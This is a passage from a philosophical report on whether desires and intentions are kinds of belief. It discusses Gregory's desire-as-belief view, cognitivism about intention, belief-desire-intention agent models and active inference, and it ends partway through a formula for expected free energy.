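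Cravings are harder to explain. Amy has been addicted to heroin for years and strongly craves it, although she believes she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that she may have a weak desire that moves her far more than it should, or a compulsion that is not a desire at all. He thinks the best description may combine these with an ordinary desire to avoid withdrawal.

T. M. Scanlon gave a milder example, in which he keeps looking eagerly at computer advertisements even though, on reflection, he judges that he has no reason to buy a new machine. Gregory doubts that Scanlon sees no reason to have one, because he would surely accept a free upgrade that involved no hassle. Gregory adds that Scanlon's desire is weaker than it feels, since people don't always think most often about what they want most. Gregory himself wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants bacon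 sandwiches, but he thinks about bacon sandwiches more often.

Neither reply works if the person sees no reason at all. Milona imagines someone who has been working in the hot sun and feels drawn to drink from a vat of red paint because it looks like a strawberry smoothie. The worker knows it would taste awful and is convinced he has no reason to drink it. His attraction is more than a bodily feeling, since he is drawn to the paint's creamy look.

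Gregory could say that this person has inconsistent beliefs. He points out in the book that beliefs can be recalcitrant, meaning that they can persist after someone has consciously rejected them. Someone may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals and still act as though they were not. But a person who still holds a belief she has rejected is being irrational, and many cravings don't seem irrational. Archer, in *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, describes a man who believes that nobody ever has a reason to do what is morally wrong. He briefly feels tempted to sabotage a colleague's project out of resentment, is horrified, and resists. If his temptation is a belief that he has a reason to do it, he has contradicted himself. But Archer thinks that merely feeling tempted isn't irrational.

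Gregory might concede that the man is slightly irrational, but this is hard to believe in the paint case. The thirsty worker seems no more confused than someone who knows that a stick in water is straight even though it looks bent. This is probably the most serious objection to Gregory's view.

### Depression and weakness of will

A depressed person may believe that she has every reason to get up and see her friends, yet feel no inclination to do so. Gregory answers that she lacks motivation, not desire. He says that desires can motivate people but don't always do so, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always. His example of weak will is Sally, who knows that she should give up smoking but carries on. If someone asked whether she would prefer to stop, she would surely say yes, and her frustration with herself makes sense only if she wants to stop. Many depressed people plausibly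 also want to do what they think worthwhile, since they are distressed that they can't. This is less plausible for those who say that they no longer care.

Archer thinks Gregory's distinction fails for a different kind of person. Sam, a diagnosed psychopath, enjoys torturing small animals. A university course convinces him that if an act is morally prohibited, he has a reason not to do it. By the end of term he is completely sure he has a reason to stop, but he feels no empathy and has no desire to stop. Gregory could say that Sam has the desire but that it doesn't motivate him. Archer replies that we have no grounds for thinking the desire is there. People have no motivation to eat live cockroaches either, and the obvious explanation is that they don't want to. Unlike Tabatha, Sam never says or does anything that suggests a hidden desire.

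Archer also considers the response that someone without empathy or guilt cannot have real moral beliefs. He points out that Sam could instead come to believe, without any such feelings, that he has a reason to avoid whatever society frowns upon.

The example stipulates that Sam has the belief but lacks the desire, which is impossible if Gregory is right. Gregory compares desire to disbelief. Stipulating a person who disbelieves something without believing it false wouldn't refute the claim that the two are the same. But that claim is intuitively obvious, as Milona observes, and Gregory's claim about desire is not. Sam seems possible, so a defender of Gregory's view has to explain why he isn't.

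### Wanting some things more than others

The hiker may be equally certain that she has a reason to drink and that she has a reason to see the view, and still want the water more. This could not happen if the strength of a desire were her confidence that she had a reason. Christian Piller illustrates the difference between confidence and value in a footnote to *Doing What Is Best*, where he contrasts being sure that his phone works only half the time with thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly.

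Gregory's solution is that the weightier someone believes a reason to do something is, the more strongly she wants to do it. The hiker is equally sure of both reasons but thinks the reason to drink is weightier. On this view, wanting one option most is believing that one ought to take it. The view also explains why desires can conflict without error. Gregory wants beer and wants to be healthy, and his beliefs that each is worthwhile are consistent.

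Milona objects that how strongly someone wants something can differ from how weighty she believes the reasons for it are. He imagines someone who strongly wants a latte and only weakly wants to spend the money on food for a homeless person. Gregory's account implies that this person believes she has weightier reason to buy the latte, and that buying it is rational, other things being equal. Milona prefers to say that desires make actions intelligible without settling which action is rational. A defender of the view must also explain how confidence and weight combine when someone is unsure of her reasons. David Lewis argued that equating desire with belief in goodness conflicts with decision theory.

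### Desire as a perception of value

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie proposed that a desire is like a perception of value. When the hiker wants water, drinking it seems good to her, whether or not she believes it is. She can doubt this appearance, just as she can doubt what she sees.

This view can explain the worker's desire to drink the paint. Drinking it seems good to him in some way, but he knows the appearance is misleading, so he is no more irrational than someone who sees an optical illusion. The same is true of the man who resists sabotaging his colleague. A depressed person can believe that seeing her friends would be good although it doesn't seem good to her, and Sam can have his new belief without any new desire. The view may also fit animals better, if things can seem good to a creature that lacks the concept of goodness.

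In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* Gregory describes two cases in which his desires followed his beliefs. The trailer for *The King's Speech* made it look excruciatingly dull, but reviews and friends told him that the film was excellent, and he wanted to see it. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling, but he had heard that the film was terrible and didn't much want to go.

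He also argues that appearances are never irrational, whereas desires can be. Suppose you would rather go to a conference by train than by plane, rather go by plane than stay at home, and rather stay at home than go by train. These preferences are irrational, but it would not be irrational if three lines appeared to you to be related in the same circular way. Similarly, if you want something and know how to get it, you ought to want the means, but you are never obliged to have a particular appearance. Finally, appearances normally justify beliefs. If desires were appearances, wanting to see a film would normally justify believing that it is good, but "because I want to see it" is not a good answer to someone who asks why you believe that.

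A defender could restrict the perceptual view to things people want for their own sake. The trailer cases would then be much weaker objections, because Gregory wanted to enjoy himself all along and only learned which film would be enjoyable. Gregory replies that desires for means also make actions rational, so this restriction would require a separate theory for them. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence. McCormack also argues that the perceptual view can explain the response they do show, because such appearances depend on earlier representations that evidence can change.

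The perceptual view explains unwanted cravings better than Gregory's view does, but it explains desires for means less well. Gregory could reply that the thirsty worker's attraction to the paint is closely related to desire but isn't desire itself. Still, it would be odd for a theory of wanting to cover Tabatha's trip to the dentist and leave out the worker's attraction to the paint.

### Identity and necessary connection

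Gregory claims that the desire is the belief. A more cautious opponent of Hume could say that the two are distinct but the belief always brings the desire with it. As Piller notes, Lewis distinguished these positions and counted both as anti-Humean.

The two positions face different objections. If the desire is the belief, neither can occur without the other, so Gregory has to explain away both Sam, who seems to have the belief without the desire, and the thirsty worker, who seems to have the desire without the belief. The cautious position leaves open where other desires come from, so only cases like Sam's threaten it. Even if Gregory could answer every counterexample, the belief might cause the desire rather than be identical to it. His case for identity therefore depends on the claim that a single state explains motivation and rational action more simply than two connected states would.

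A weaker view is that the belief brings the desire only in someone who is fully rational. A depressed person who lacks the desire would then not be a counterexample, because she would be less than fully rational. Piller argues that even Humeans must accept a connection of this sort for beliefs about one's own reasons, because someone who believes that her reasons favour an option but is not at all moved to take it is not rational. A Humean can agree and still hold that the belief and the desire are separate states. On that view, the hiker may acquire the goal of reaching water by coming to believe that she has a reason to reach it, although the goal is not itself a belief.

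## The view that to intend something is to believe one will do it

The hiker can believe she has a reason to reach the spring without having decided to go there. Once she does decide, she can usually say what she will be doing for the next hour. Cognitivists about intention think this is because deciding gives her a belief. On their view, her intention to take the left branch is, or at least includes, the belief that she will take it. That belief is about her future and need not be about what is good. The view therefore covers only goals she has settled on pursuing. While she is still choosing between the branches, she wants water but has no belief about which one she will take.

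### What turns a belief into an intention

People believe many things about their own futures that they do not intend. The hiker may expect to get blisters, for instance. Cognitivists have to explain how her belief that she will go left differs from her belief about the blisters.

In 1976 Gilbert Harman proposed that intentions are conclusions of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. Kieran Setiya objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention that people sometimes intend things spontaneously, for no particular reason. Harman later defined an intention by its effects, as a belief about what one is doing or will do that can guide and motivate action, and Setiya holds a similar view. For example, the hiker's belief that she will go left makes her turn left at the fork and think about what she needs for the climb, whereas her belief that she will get blisters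 doesn't make her look for ways to get them.

Velleman explained how such a belief could move anyone. In his early account, people have a general desire to know what they are doing, and they can satisfy it by doing what they already expect to do. Once the hiker expects to go left, turning right would leave her puzzled by her own behaviour, so the desire for self-knowledge moves her to go left. For Velleman, an intention is an expectation that fulfils itself in this way and that the person has because she wants it fulfilled. He later replaced the desire with an aim that operates below the level of the person's wishes. Bratman objected that either mechanism would work on too many beliefs. If the hiker expects to trip over a step, her desire for self-knowledge should move her to trip. Velleman's definition keeps this expectation from counting as an intention, because she doesn't want to trip,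 but it doesn't explain why the expectation doesn't move her to trip.

These accounts allow that an intention may be more than a belief, but Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that it is just a belief. They borrow Anscombe's example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam". He may say this because he hasn't studied, or because he plans to fail to impress someone. He believes the same thing in both cases, but in the second his belief is an intention, because he holds it in light of his reasoning that failing is worthwhile.

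They use the same idea to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. Petra intends to fly to Paris and knows that her flight will contribute to global warming. She believes she will do both, and she may have weighed the pollution when deciding whether to go. But she sees buying a ticket as a means to reaching Paris and the pollution only as an effect of flying. On their view, only beliefs with a place in her plan of means and ends are intentions. This gives the right result, but it relies heavily on the idea of a plan of means and ends, which a critic of cognitivism can use too.

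### The argument from consistency

Part of the case for cognitivism comes from how people talk. People usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a statement of belief. Paul Grice also noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". Donald Davidson replied that perhaps the act of saying "I will", rather than the intention, commits a speaker to the belief. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that Davidson then can't explain how anyone expresses an intention, as opposed to a related belief.

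The best argument for the view is that it explains why intentions have to be consistent. Suppose the hiker intends to go left and also to go right, although she knows she has time for only one branch. If intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, she believes that she will go left, that she will go right, and that she will not do both. These beliefs can't all be true, so her mistake is holding contradictory beliefs. An intention that conflicts with her other beliefs would be irrational for the same reason. Desires don't have to be consistent, so a theory that treats intentions as only strong desires would have trouble explaining her mistake.

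Cognitivists hope to explain means-end coherence, the requirement that people intend the means to their ends, in the same way. If the hiker intends to reach the spring, she believes that she will reach it. If she also believes that she can't get there without crossing a stream, she should conclude that she will cross the stream. If she intends to reach the spring but has no view about the crossing, she has missed an obvious consequence of her beliefs.

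Marušić and Schwenkler think even Bratman, the best-known opponent of cognitivism, has to accept part of this argument. Bratman says a person's intentions and beliefs must together form a consistent model of her future. Imagining rain while believing it is sunny is not irrational, because what one imagines doesn't have to be true. They conclude that if it *is* irrational for an intention to conflict with a belief, then intentions also have to be true, and a state that has to be true is a belief.

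This conclusion doesn't follow, because other things besides beliefs need to be consistent with the facts. A guide who told her party to be at both the spring and the viewpoint at noon would have made a mistake, because nobody could follow both instructions, although instructions are not beliefs. Conflicting intentions may be faulty for the same reason. The argument also rules out too much for anyone who thinks, as some critics of Bratman do, that it can be rational to intend to hit both targets in the linked video games. Contradictory beliefs are never rational, so cognitivism seems to leave no room for exceptions.

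A weaker theory would also explain the requirement. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, but that this belief is no part of the intention. On Clark's view, the hiker with two intentions would still have contradictory beliefs. The argument from consistency therefore supports a necessary connection between intention and belief more strongly than it supports their identity, as was also true for desires and beliefs about reasons.

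### Knowing what one is doing

Someone watching the hiker has to look to find out that she is walking up the left branch, but the hiker herself doesn't seem to find out this way. Anscombe called the hiker's knowledge of what she is doing "practical knowledge". She described it as knowledge "without observation", and meant that it doesn't come from inference either. She thought that an action is intentional when the question "Why are you doing that?", in a certain sense, applies to it. If the hiker answered "I didn't know I was", the question would not apply, and she would not be walking up the left branch intentionally.

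She still needs her eyes to tell whether she has taken the correct path, and Anscombe accepted that practical knowledge often depends partly on observation. The claim is that such knowledge goes beyond what observation and earlier evidence could provide. Cognitivists welcome this claim because to know something is usually to believe it. Anscombe may not have been a cognitivist, though. She held that when someone fails to do what they intend, and the failure isn't due to a false belief about the means, the mistake is in what they did, as it was for the shopper who bought margarine.

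Grice thought that cognitivism turns decision into "licensed wishful thinking". The hiker's wish to go left would lead her to believe that she will, and wanting something to be true is normally a bad reason for believing it. He proposed instead that she infers that she will go left from her knowledge that she has decided to and is able to.

Harman and Velleman reply that a person may form a belief ahead of the evidence if she knows that it will be true once she has formed it, and that she will then have enough evidence for it. The hiker meets this condition when she decides to turn left. But a man at the edge of a chasm might also meet it, even if he has no evidence that he can jump across and knows only that believing he will succeed would ensure that he did. Rae Langton used such a case to object that cognitivists turn intention into a leap of faith. Setiya answers that people don't need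 the usual prior evidence when they know how to do the thing in question, and that the hiker knows how to walk while the man doesn't know how to jump a chasm.

Marušić and Schwenkler question whether people could settle what they will do by consulting evidence. In their example, Daniel is invited to a wedding that he is clearly able to attend, and a friend asks whether he will be there. Normally he will answer by thinking about whether he would enjoy it, what it would cost and whether he has an obligation to go, rather than by looking for signs of what he is likely to do. While the choice is up to him, there is no independent fact about his attendance for his answer to reflect. They allow that Daniel might decide and then infer that he will go, but they think it simpler to say that his decision is his belief about what he will do.

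Their account is simpler, but Grice's better explains cases where people doubt themselves. If Daniel learns that he forgets half the weddings he decides to attend, he should become less confident that he will be at this one, though his decision to go can be as firm as before. We would expect this if he infers from his decision that he will go, since learning about his forgetfulness would weaken that inference.

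Davidson thought the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief was that reasons for intending to do something generally differ from reasons for believing one will do it. The enjoyment Daniel would get from going is a reason for him to go, but a prediction that he will go needs evidence. Velleman responded by treating practical reasoning as a kind of theoretical reasoning, which aims to find out what is true. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* also attempts such a reduction, though it acknowledges that the prospects may look bleak. Marušić and Schwenkler keep the two kinds of reasoning separate but say that both can end in a belief.

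### The carbon copier

Davidson's best-known counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies, but doubts that the tenth will be legible. If all ten come out, he intended to make ten copies and did so intentionally, even though he never believed that he was making them.

Harman and Velleman both say that in such cases the person intends only to try. But if so, the man who tries and produces only nine legible copies has done everything he intended, which seems wrong. People can also doubt that they will try. Someone who intends to post her bills on the way to work, but knows she is forgetful, may not believe that she will even look for a postbox.

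Michael Thompson pointed out that a person can be doing something without being certain to finish it, as a pedestrian can be crossing the road when a car hits her. The copier may therefore know that he is making ten copies even if he isn't sure that the carbon is going through the first time. This helps with actions already under way, but less with the forgetful woman, who has not yet begun what she intends to do.

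Setiya answers that belief comes in degrees. The copier is more confident of making ten copies than he would be if he didn't intend to, and perhaps that is all that intention requires. This fits the case well, but it weakens the argument from consistency. Suppose the player of the two linked video games has a credence of 0.4 in hitting each target and knows that he can't hit both. These credences are coherent. If intending requires only a raised credence, he could intend both hits without any fault in his beliefs, and cognitivists could no longer explain why incompatible intentions are irrational.

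Marušić and Schwenkler treat the uncertainty as part of what the person intends. If Petra fears that airline workers will strike, she intends to fly to Paris provided there is no strike, and she fully believes that she will fly if there is none. Her planning fits this, since she won't book a hotel room she can't cancel. Similarly, they say that Isaac, a basketball player who is good but not perfect at free throws, intends to make the shot on the condition that he doesn't shoot it wrongly. This is much less convincing than the strike case, because "I will make it unless I shoot it wrongly" is close to "I will make it unless I miss", which nearly anyone could believe. The goal that guides Isaac's arm is to get the ball through the hoop.

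Richard Holton thinks the dispute went wrong by asking only about outright belief. According to the *Bibliography* of his own work, his 2008 article introduces partial intentions, which stand to full intentions much as partial beliefs stand to full ones. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes one of his examples. A man wants to clear a fallen tree from his driveway. He will try to lever it off with a crowbar, then cut it up with a chainsaw, then drag it with his car, and if all that fails he will call an expensive removal service. Holton says the man partially intends each of these and fully intends none. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with crediting him instead with one full intention, to lever the tree first, saw it if that fails, and so on. Holton had mentioned this alternative himself.

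A cognitivist might use partial intentions to match the copier's partial belief with a partial intention. But the copier's intention doesn't seem partial, because he has no other plan in reserve and is pressing as hard as he can. Holton doesn't draw the cognitivist conclusion either. He thinks the main relations between intention and belief concern how the two ought to fit together, and that neither is part of the other.

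### Bratman's objection and his alternative

Bratman argues that cognitivism also misidentifies the fault when someone fails to intend the means to her end. Suppose the hiker intends to reach the spring tomorrow and believes she will get there only if she decides to set an alarm. She hasn't decided to, but she misremembers and thinks she has. She therefore believes she will set the alarm and reach the spring. Her beliefs are coherent, so she has met the requirement on belief that was supposed to explain means-end coherence. But she has still broken the requirement on intention, because she intends the end but not the means.

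A cognitivist can reply that she is wrong about her own mind. But a false belief is not necessarily an inconsistent one, and her memory lapse might be quite reasonable. Marušić and Schwenkler avoid the problem by not trying to derive the rules for intention from the rules for belief. For them, her belief about the alarm is not an intention, because it rests on a supposed memory and not on practical reasoning. This answers the objection well, but it means they can't use the rules for belief to explain the rules for intention, which was part of cognitivism's appeal.

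Bratman treats intention as a third kind of state, beside belief and desire, because of the role plans play in coordinating action. Once people form an intention, they tend not to reconsider it, and they use it as a starting point for working out the means. Plans are usually incomplete at first. A hiker may decide in the morning to spend the day on the mountain and settle the route later. Deciding early also lets her choose while she can think clearly, before she is tired and tempted to stop. Bratman says that intentions must be consistent because, in the long run, consistent plans help people get what they rationally want.

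Even if having stable plans is useful in general, that explanation doesn't show that sticking to a plan is rational when it does no good. Bratman has since added that consistency is part of governing oneself, and that self-government has value apart from its results. He also holds that the requirement forbids only a combination of states. If the hiker intends to reach the spring and sees that she must cross the stream, she can satisfy the requirement by intending to cross or by giving up her intention to reach the spring.

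This matters because an intention should not create reasons too easily. If deciding to take a dangerous route gave the hiker a new reason to take it, she could justify a bad choice just by making it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. One way to avoid this is to say that only her reasons for the end support the means, but White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues that such accounts go wrong when several options are rationally permissible. If she had equally good reason to go left or right, those reasons would favour preparing for the right branch as much as for the left, even after she had chosen the left. White also rejects the view that her intention matters as a prediction, by making it likely that preparations for the left branch will be useful. This counts against treating an intention as one more forecast to plan around, but it does not refute Marušić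 and Schwenkler, who deny that intentions are predictions from evidence.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, holds that no third state is necessary. On his account, an intention is a desire paired with a belief, and such pairs explain the facts Bratman uses to argue for a further state. The hiker's intention might then be her desire for water together with beliefs about how she will get it. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that desires settle nothing, so any commitment in such a pair must come from the beliefs.

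### Belief-desire-intention models

Computer scientists have built Bratman's theory into formal models of agents. In a typical belief-desire-intention model, an agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. It updates its beliefs, considers which desires it could pursue, adopts some of them as intentions, and then works out how to achieve them. Its existing intentions rule out incompatible options, so it doesn't have to reconsider everything at each step.

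Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave an influential logical version in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They use possible worlds, where a world is a complete way that events might unfold. Let *B* be the set of worlds compatible with everything the agent believes, and let *G* be the set of worlds she has chosen, in the sense that they are compatible with her goals. Then

the agent believes *p* if *p* is true in every world in *B*;

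the agent has *p* as a goal if *p* is true in every world in *G*.

They also require every world in *G* to be in *B*, because a realistic agent doesn't choose a future that she thinks will not happen. If *p* is true in every world in *B*, it is then true in every world in *G*, so whatever she believes is also one of her goals. The hiker believes that the sun will set this evening, so the sunset counts as one of her goals, even if she would prefer more daylight.

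Cohen and Levesque did not think that people pursue the sunset. They then defined a persistent goal as something the agent believes is not yet true, wants to be true later, and will not give up until she believes that it has come about or never can. They defined an intention as a persistent goal to perform an action, so nobody intends the sunset, because it is not something she does. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff changed the relation between the sets of worlds in their 1991 model so that an agent can believe something is inevitable without having it as a goal.

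The problem arises because the definition counts whatever all the chosen futures have in common as a goal. The sunset is in all of them, but the hiker doesn't act to bring it about. A goal in the ordinary sense has to affect what an agent does, and a list of the futures she accepts doesn't show which of their features affect her actions. The definition therefore fails to distinguish what she aims at from what she merely expects, just as the simplest form of cognitivism failed to distinguish Petra's flight from its pollution.

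Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri treat inevitability in the opposite way. In their account, a goal becomes an intention only if it passes a series of tests that depend on the agent's beliefs. First, something must activate the goal, such as the hiker's belief that her bottle is nearly empty. The goal is then eliminated if she believes that it is already satisfied or impossible, as in Boella and colleagues' account, or if she believes that it will come about without her. If she believes that rain is certain to fill her bottle within the hour, she has no need to pursue water. A goal that remains must compete with her others, and the result depends on her beliefs about costs, conflicts, importance and urgency. Finally, she must believe that she knows a way to achieve the goal and that she has the skill and the conditions to carry it out.

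On this account, a false belief at any stage can prevent an intention from forming or allow one that should not have formed. But an intention can depend on a dozen beliefs without being a belief. The hiker could hold all of them and still not have made up her mind because she was tired of deciding.

### When a belief makes itself true

In most of these examples, the hiker's beliefs about the world have no effect on whether they are true. The spring is where it is, whatever she thinks. Her beliefs about her own success are different. If she doubts that she will reach the spring before dark she may dawdle, and if she is confident she may walk faster. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance that she will get there if her credence that she will is *p*, and suppose it takes these values:

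| Her credence that she will arrive | The chance that she will arrive |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |

If her credence is 0.5 and she knows how *f* works, she has to revise it, because her chance is 0.7. Revising it may change the chance again. At 0.2 and at 0.9 she has nothing to correct, since each of these credences produces a chance equal to it. Mathematicians call such values fixed points. Even if she knew everything about the path, her legs and the effect of confidence on her pace, she could not work out from this evidence which of the two credences to have.

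A common, finer measure of accuracy is the square of the gap between her credence and the truth, counting 1 if she arrives and 0 if she doesn't. Her expected error is then 0.16 at the lower fixed point and 0.09 at the higher one, so the measure favours confidence, but only because 0.9 is closer to certainty than 0.2 is. If the lower fixed point were at 0.05, her expected error there would be about 0.05, and the measure would favour being nearly sure that she will go without water. It favours whichever fixed point makes her future easier to predict, however good or bad that future is.

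If the hiker wants water, her goal gives her an obvious reason to prefer a credence of 0.9. Harman and Velleman's condition, that a belief will be true and well supported once she has formed it, allows either credence. On Velleman's early account, her wish for the outcome determines which one she forms. Marušić and Schwenkler deny that intentions are self-fulfilling beliefs. They think she should intend to reach the spring because reaching it is worthwhile, and never because it would be useful to believe that she will. Their distinction is clear when she is choosing a branch, which is up to her, but it is harder to apply to her pace, which depends partly on a confidence that she doesn't directly control.

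Anna Salamon, who writes about practical rationality, distinguishes predicting something from "believing in" it. A prediction is like a bet on an outcome that the bet does not affect. Believing in something is more like pledging money to a crowdfunded project that goes ahead only if enough people pledge. Suppose the hiker's club wants to rebuild a ruined hut beside the spring, and will succeed only if most members give up their weekends. A member who says "I believe in this hut" may be offering her weekends and inviting others to do the same. Asking only how likely the hut is to be rebuilt would miss part of what she means, because the likelihood depends on how many people join her. She also has to ask whether the hut is worth rebuilding.

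In this report's terms, believing in the hut is closer to an intention than to a belief. It should still depend on evidence, since if the ground turned out too unstable to build on, she should stop. She can also believe in the hut while giving it a credence of only 0.3, just as the carbon copier can intend to make ten copies while doubting that he is making them.

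## The view that goals are predictions an agent makes true

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that a goal is a prediction and that all action is a way of making predictions true. For example, a hiker who walks faster because she expects to arrive helps make her expectation true. The view comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will pick up and changes to reduce its errors. Active inference, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, applies the same idea to action.

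### Two ways to remove a mismatch

An agent can resolve a mismatch between a prediction and an observation by revising the prediction or by acting to make it true. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) describes someone in a park who predicts that an approaching shape is a dog, then revises the prediction when she sees the features of a fox. When she reaches for a cup, however, her brain predicts the sight and feel of grasping it. This prediction is false at first, and the resulting error makes her muscles contract until the prediction comes true.

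The perceptual half of this is close to conditionalisation. The theory measures how badly an observation *o* fits an agent's model by its surprise, −ln P(*o*), which is high when the model made *o* improbable. Calculating this exactly can mean considering every possible cause of the observation, which is usually impractical. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, explain that the agent instead reduces its variational free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise:

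F = D(Q(*s*) ‖ P(*s* | *o*)) − ln P(*o*)

Here Q(*s*) is the agent's current credence in each state *s* of the world, and P(*s* | *o*) is the credence it should have after observing *o*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive when they differ:

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(*x*) × ln(Q(*x*) / P(*x*)), summed over all possibilities *x*.

Suppose the hiker had given hoofprints on the left branch a probability of 0.2 if the spring was on the left and 0.1 if it was on the right. Her overall probability for hoofprints was then 0.16, so seeing them has a surprise of about 1.83. If her credence that the spring is on the left stays at 0.6, F is about 1.89. If she raises it to 0.75, the divergence disappears and F falls to 1.83. F can't fall below the surprise, which is fixed now that she has seen the prints. But she can affect what she observes next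 by acting.

Now suppose an engineer builds a robot to shake hands. Its controller stores a predicted height *m* for the joined hands, and a sensor measures their actual height *h*. A single parameter *k*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the controller revises the prediction:

new *m* = *m* + *k* × (*h* − *m*)

The motors then push towards the new prediction. Say the robot predicts a height of 100 cm and the other person's hand is at 90 cm. If *k* is 1, the prediction drops to 90 and the robot yields completely. If *k* is 0, the prediction stays at 100 and the robot pulls the other hand up. If *k* is 0.3, the prediction drops to 97 and the robot pushes to close the remaining 7 cm.

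The stored height behaves like a belief when *k* is 1 and like a desire when *k* is 0. Michael Smith argued that no state could both disappear and endure when a perception contradicts it. When *k* is 0.3, the stored height does neither, because it shifts 3 cm toward the perceived height and the robot tries to change the world by the remaining 7 cm. This is fairly close to the single relation with two directions that Frost doubted, but *k* determines only which side moves, while Anscombe's shopping list was about which side is mistaken.

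Researchers have built systems that make a similar trade-off. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) describes a simulation by Ohata and Tani in which a humanoid robot and a person imitated each other's movements. Free energy can be split into a term for how well the robot's estimate fits its observations and a term for how far that estimate departs from what the robot predicted. When the second term dominated, the robot tended to ignore the person and keep to its original movement. In *Shall We Dance?* (2026), Hashimoto, Tani and Kasahara describe a robot that dances hand in hand with a person. If the person pulls the robot towards a different pattern, the prediction error makes it update its estimate and change pattern.

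### Speaking and reaching

In people, the counterpart of *k* depends on precision, the theory's term for how reliable the brain takes a prediction to be compared with the evidence against it. Speech is a useful test case because speakers hear themselves as they talk. Researchers can alter a speaker's voice almost instantly, so that she says "head" but hears "had". She could decide that she said "had", or she could adjust her tongue until she hears "head".

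Bradshaw and colleagues compare active inference with two established models of speech, DIVA and state feedback control. In DIVA, the brain combines preplanned motor commands with corrections based on the sound it hears. In state feedback control, the brain estimates where the tongue and lips are and separately represents where they should be. An unexpected sound changes the estimate, and the tongue moves if the estimate differs from the desired position. This model therefore uses one state that works like a belief and another that works like a desire.

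In active inference, the brain predicts how the muscles and joints will feel instead of issuing motor commands, and reflexes make the prediction true. This is simpler because one model generates the predictions for both listening and speaking, but something has to determine whether an error changes the prediction or the movement. Bradshaw and colleagues offer an active inference account of how speakers correct an altered sound and gradually adapt to it. They present the framework partly as a source of hypotheses for future experiments, and acknowledge that it does not yet explain how the brain learns which muscle positions produce which sounds.

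One of the three, Clare Press, had earlier co-written an influential objection to the idea that a single kind of prediction is enough. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) quotes Van de Cruys, Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, who wrote that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Yon and colleagues reply that a single state cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be on the mug. On the view they oppose, the brain starts a movement by predicting that the hand is already on the mug and giving little weight to the sensory evidence that it isn't. The more weight the brain gives the prediction, the less it gives the evidence, just as the robot learns nothing about the other hand when *k* is 0. But people watch their hands as they reach and correct the movement when something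 unexpected disturbs it.

Yon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence. People with addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it, and researchers attribute "liking" and "wanting" to different mechanisms. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are weaker evidence than the reaching movements, because someone who thinks the desire for a drug is a prediction of taking it need not think it is also a prediction of enjoying it. The article is a short commentary and cites no brain recordings that show separate signals for what a person expects and what she wants. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not separate the two, and object only to the claim that no level does.

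### The dark room

If the brain only reduces prediction errors, it is hard to see why people don't find a dark, quiet room, predict darkness and stay there. Defenders of predictive processing usually reply that people also predict that they will be fed and warm. Someone in a dark room would get hungry, and her hunger would conflict with that prediction until she went out to eat.

A starving person's prediction that she will be fed has to resist revision. Otherwise, as the philosopher Colin Klein pointed out, she could remove the prediction error by no longer expecting to eat. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this version of the theory "optimistic". They describe an early simulation in which Friston and colleagues first showed an agent the correct sequence of actions without letting it intervene. Once they let it act, it made its observations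 match the sequence it had learned. The agent needed no reward, but only because the researchers had chosen what it would learn to expect.

Klein also raised a more difficult problem about learning. Suppose the hiker's thirst consists in predicting that she drinks when her throat is dry. The prediction has to survive hours without water, or she would stop looking for any. But if she learns that the spring is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. Both are evidence that she won't be drinking, so the theory has to explain why only the second should affect the prediction. Adding the condition "unless the water is contaminated" would not be enough, because the prediction would need endlessly many other conditions like it. A Humean can say more simply that she no longer wants this water, and that her other beliefs stay the same.

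Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, try to explain what makes some predictions stubborn. They borrow the term "first priors" from Allen and Tsakiris, who used it for predictions about bodily conditions a person needs to stay alive, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5°C. Because body temperature is stable, the brain gives any deviation high precision, and correcting it takes priority over other actions. People also want many things they don't need to survive, so Kiverstein and colleagues extend the idea to habits and skills, such as having coffee in the morning. They argue that feelings help set the precision of predictions from moment to moment because they register whether things are going well or badly for the person.

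This could help with the contaminated spring, since disgust might reduce the weight of the hiker's prediction that she will drink, even though hours of thirst had not. But if feelings register what is good or bad for her, and so determine which predictions she acts on, they play much of the role that a Humean gives to desires. Habits are also an unreliable guide to what people want. Sally wants to give up smoking, but she can predict with great confidence that she will smoke tomorrow. If this prediction counts as a desire to smoke, her desire to stop must be a different prediction, probably one that her own experience contradicts.

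### How an agent chooses between plans

The hiker also has to compare branches that she has not yet walked. Junker and colleagues trace the version of active inference that can do this to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues. The agent predicts the outcomes of each plan and calculates the plan's expected free energy, with a lower score being better. One common form of the calculation is

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

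risk = D(Q(*o* | plan) ‖ P\*(*o*))

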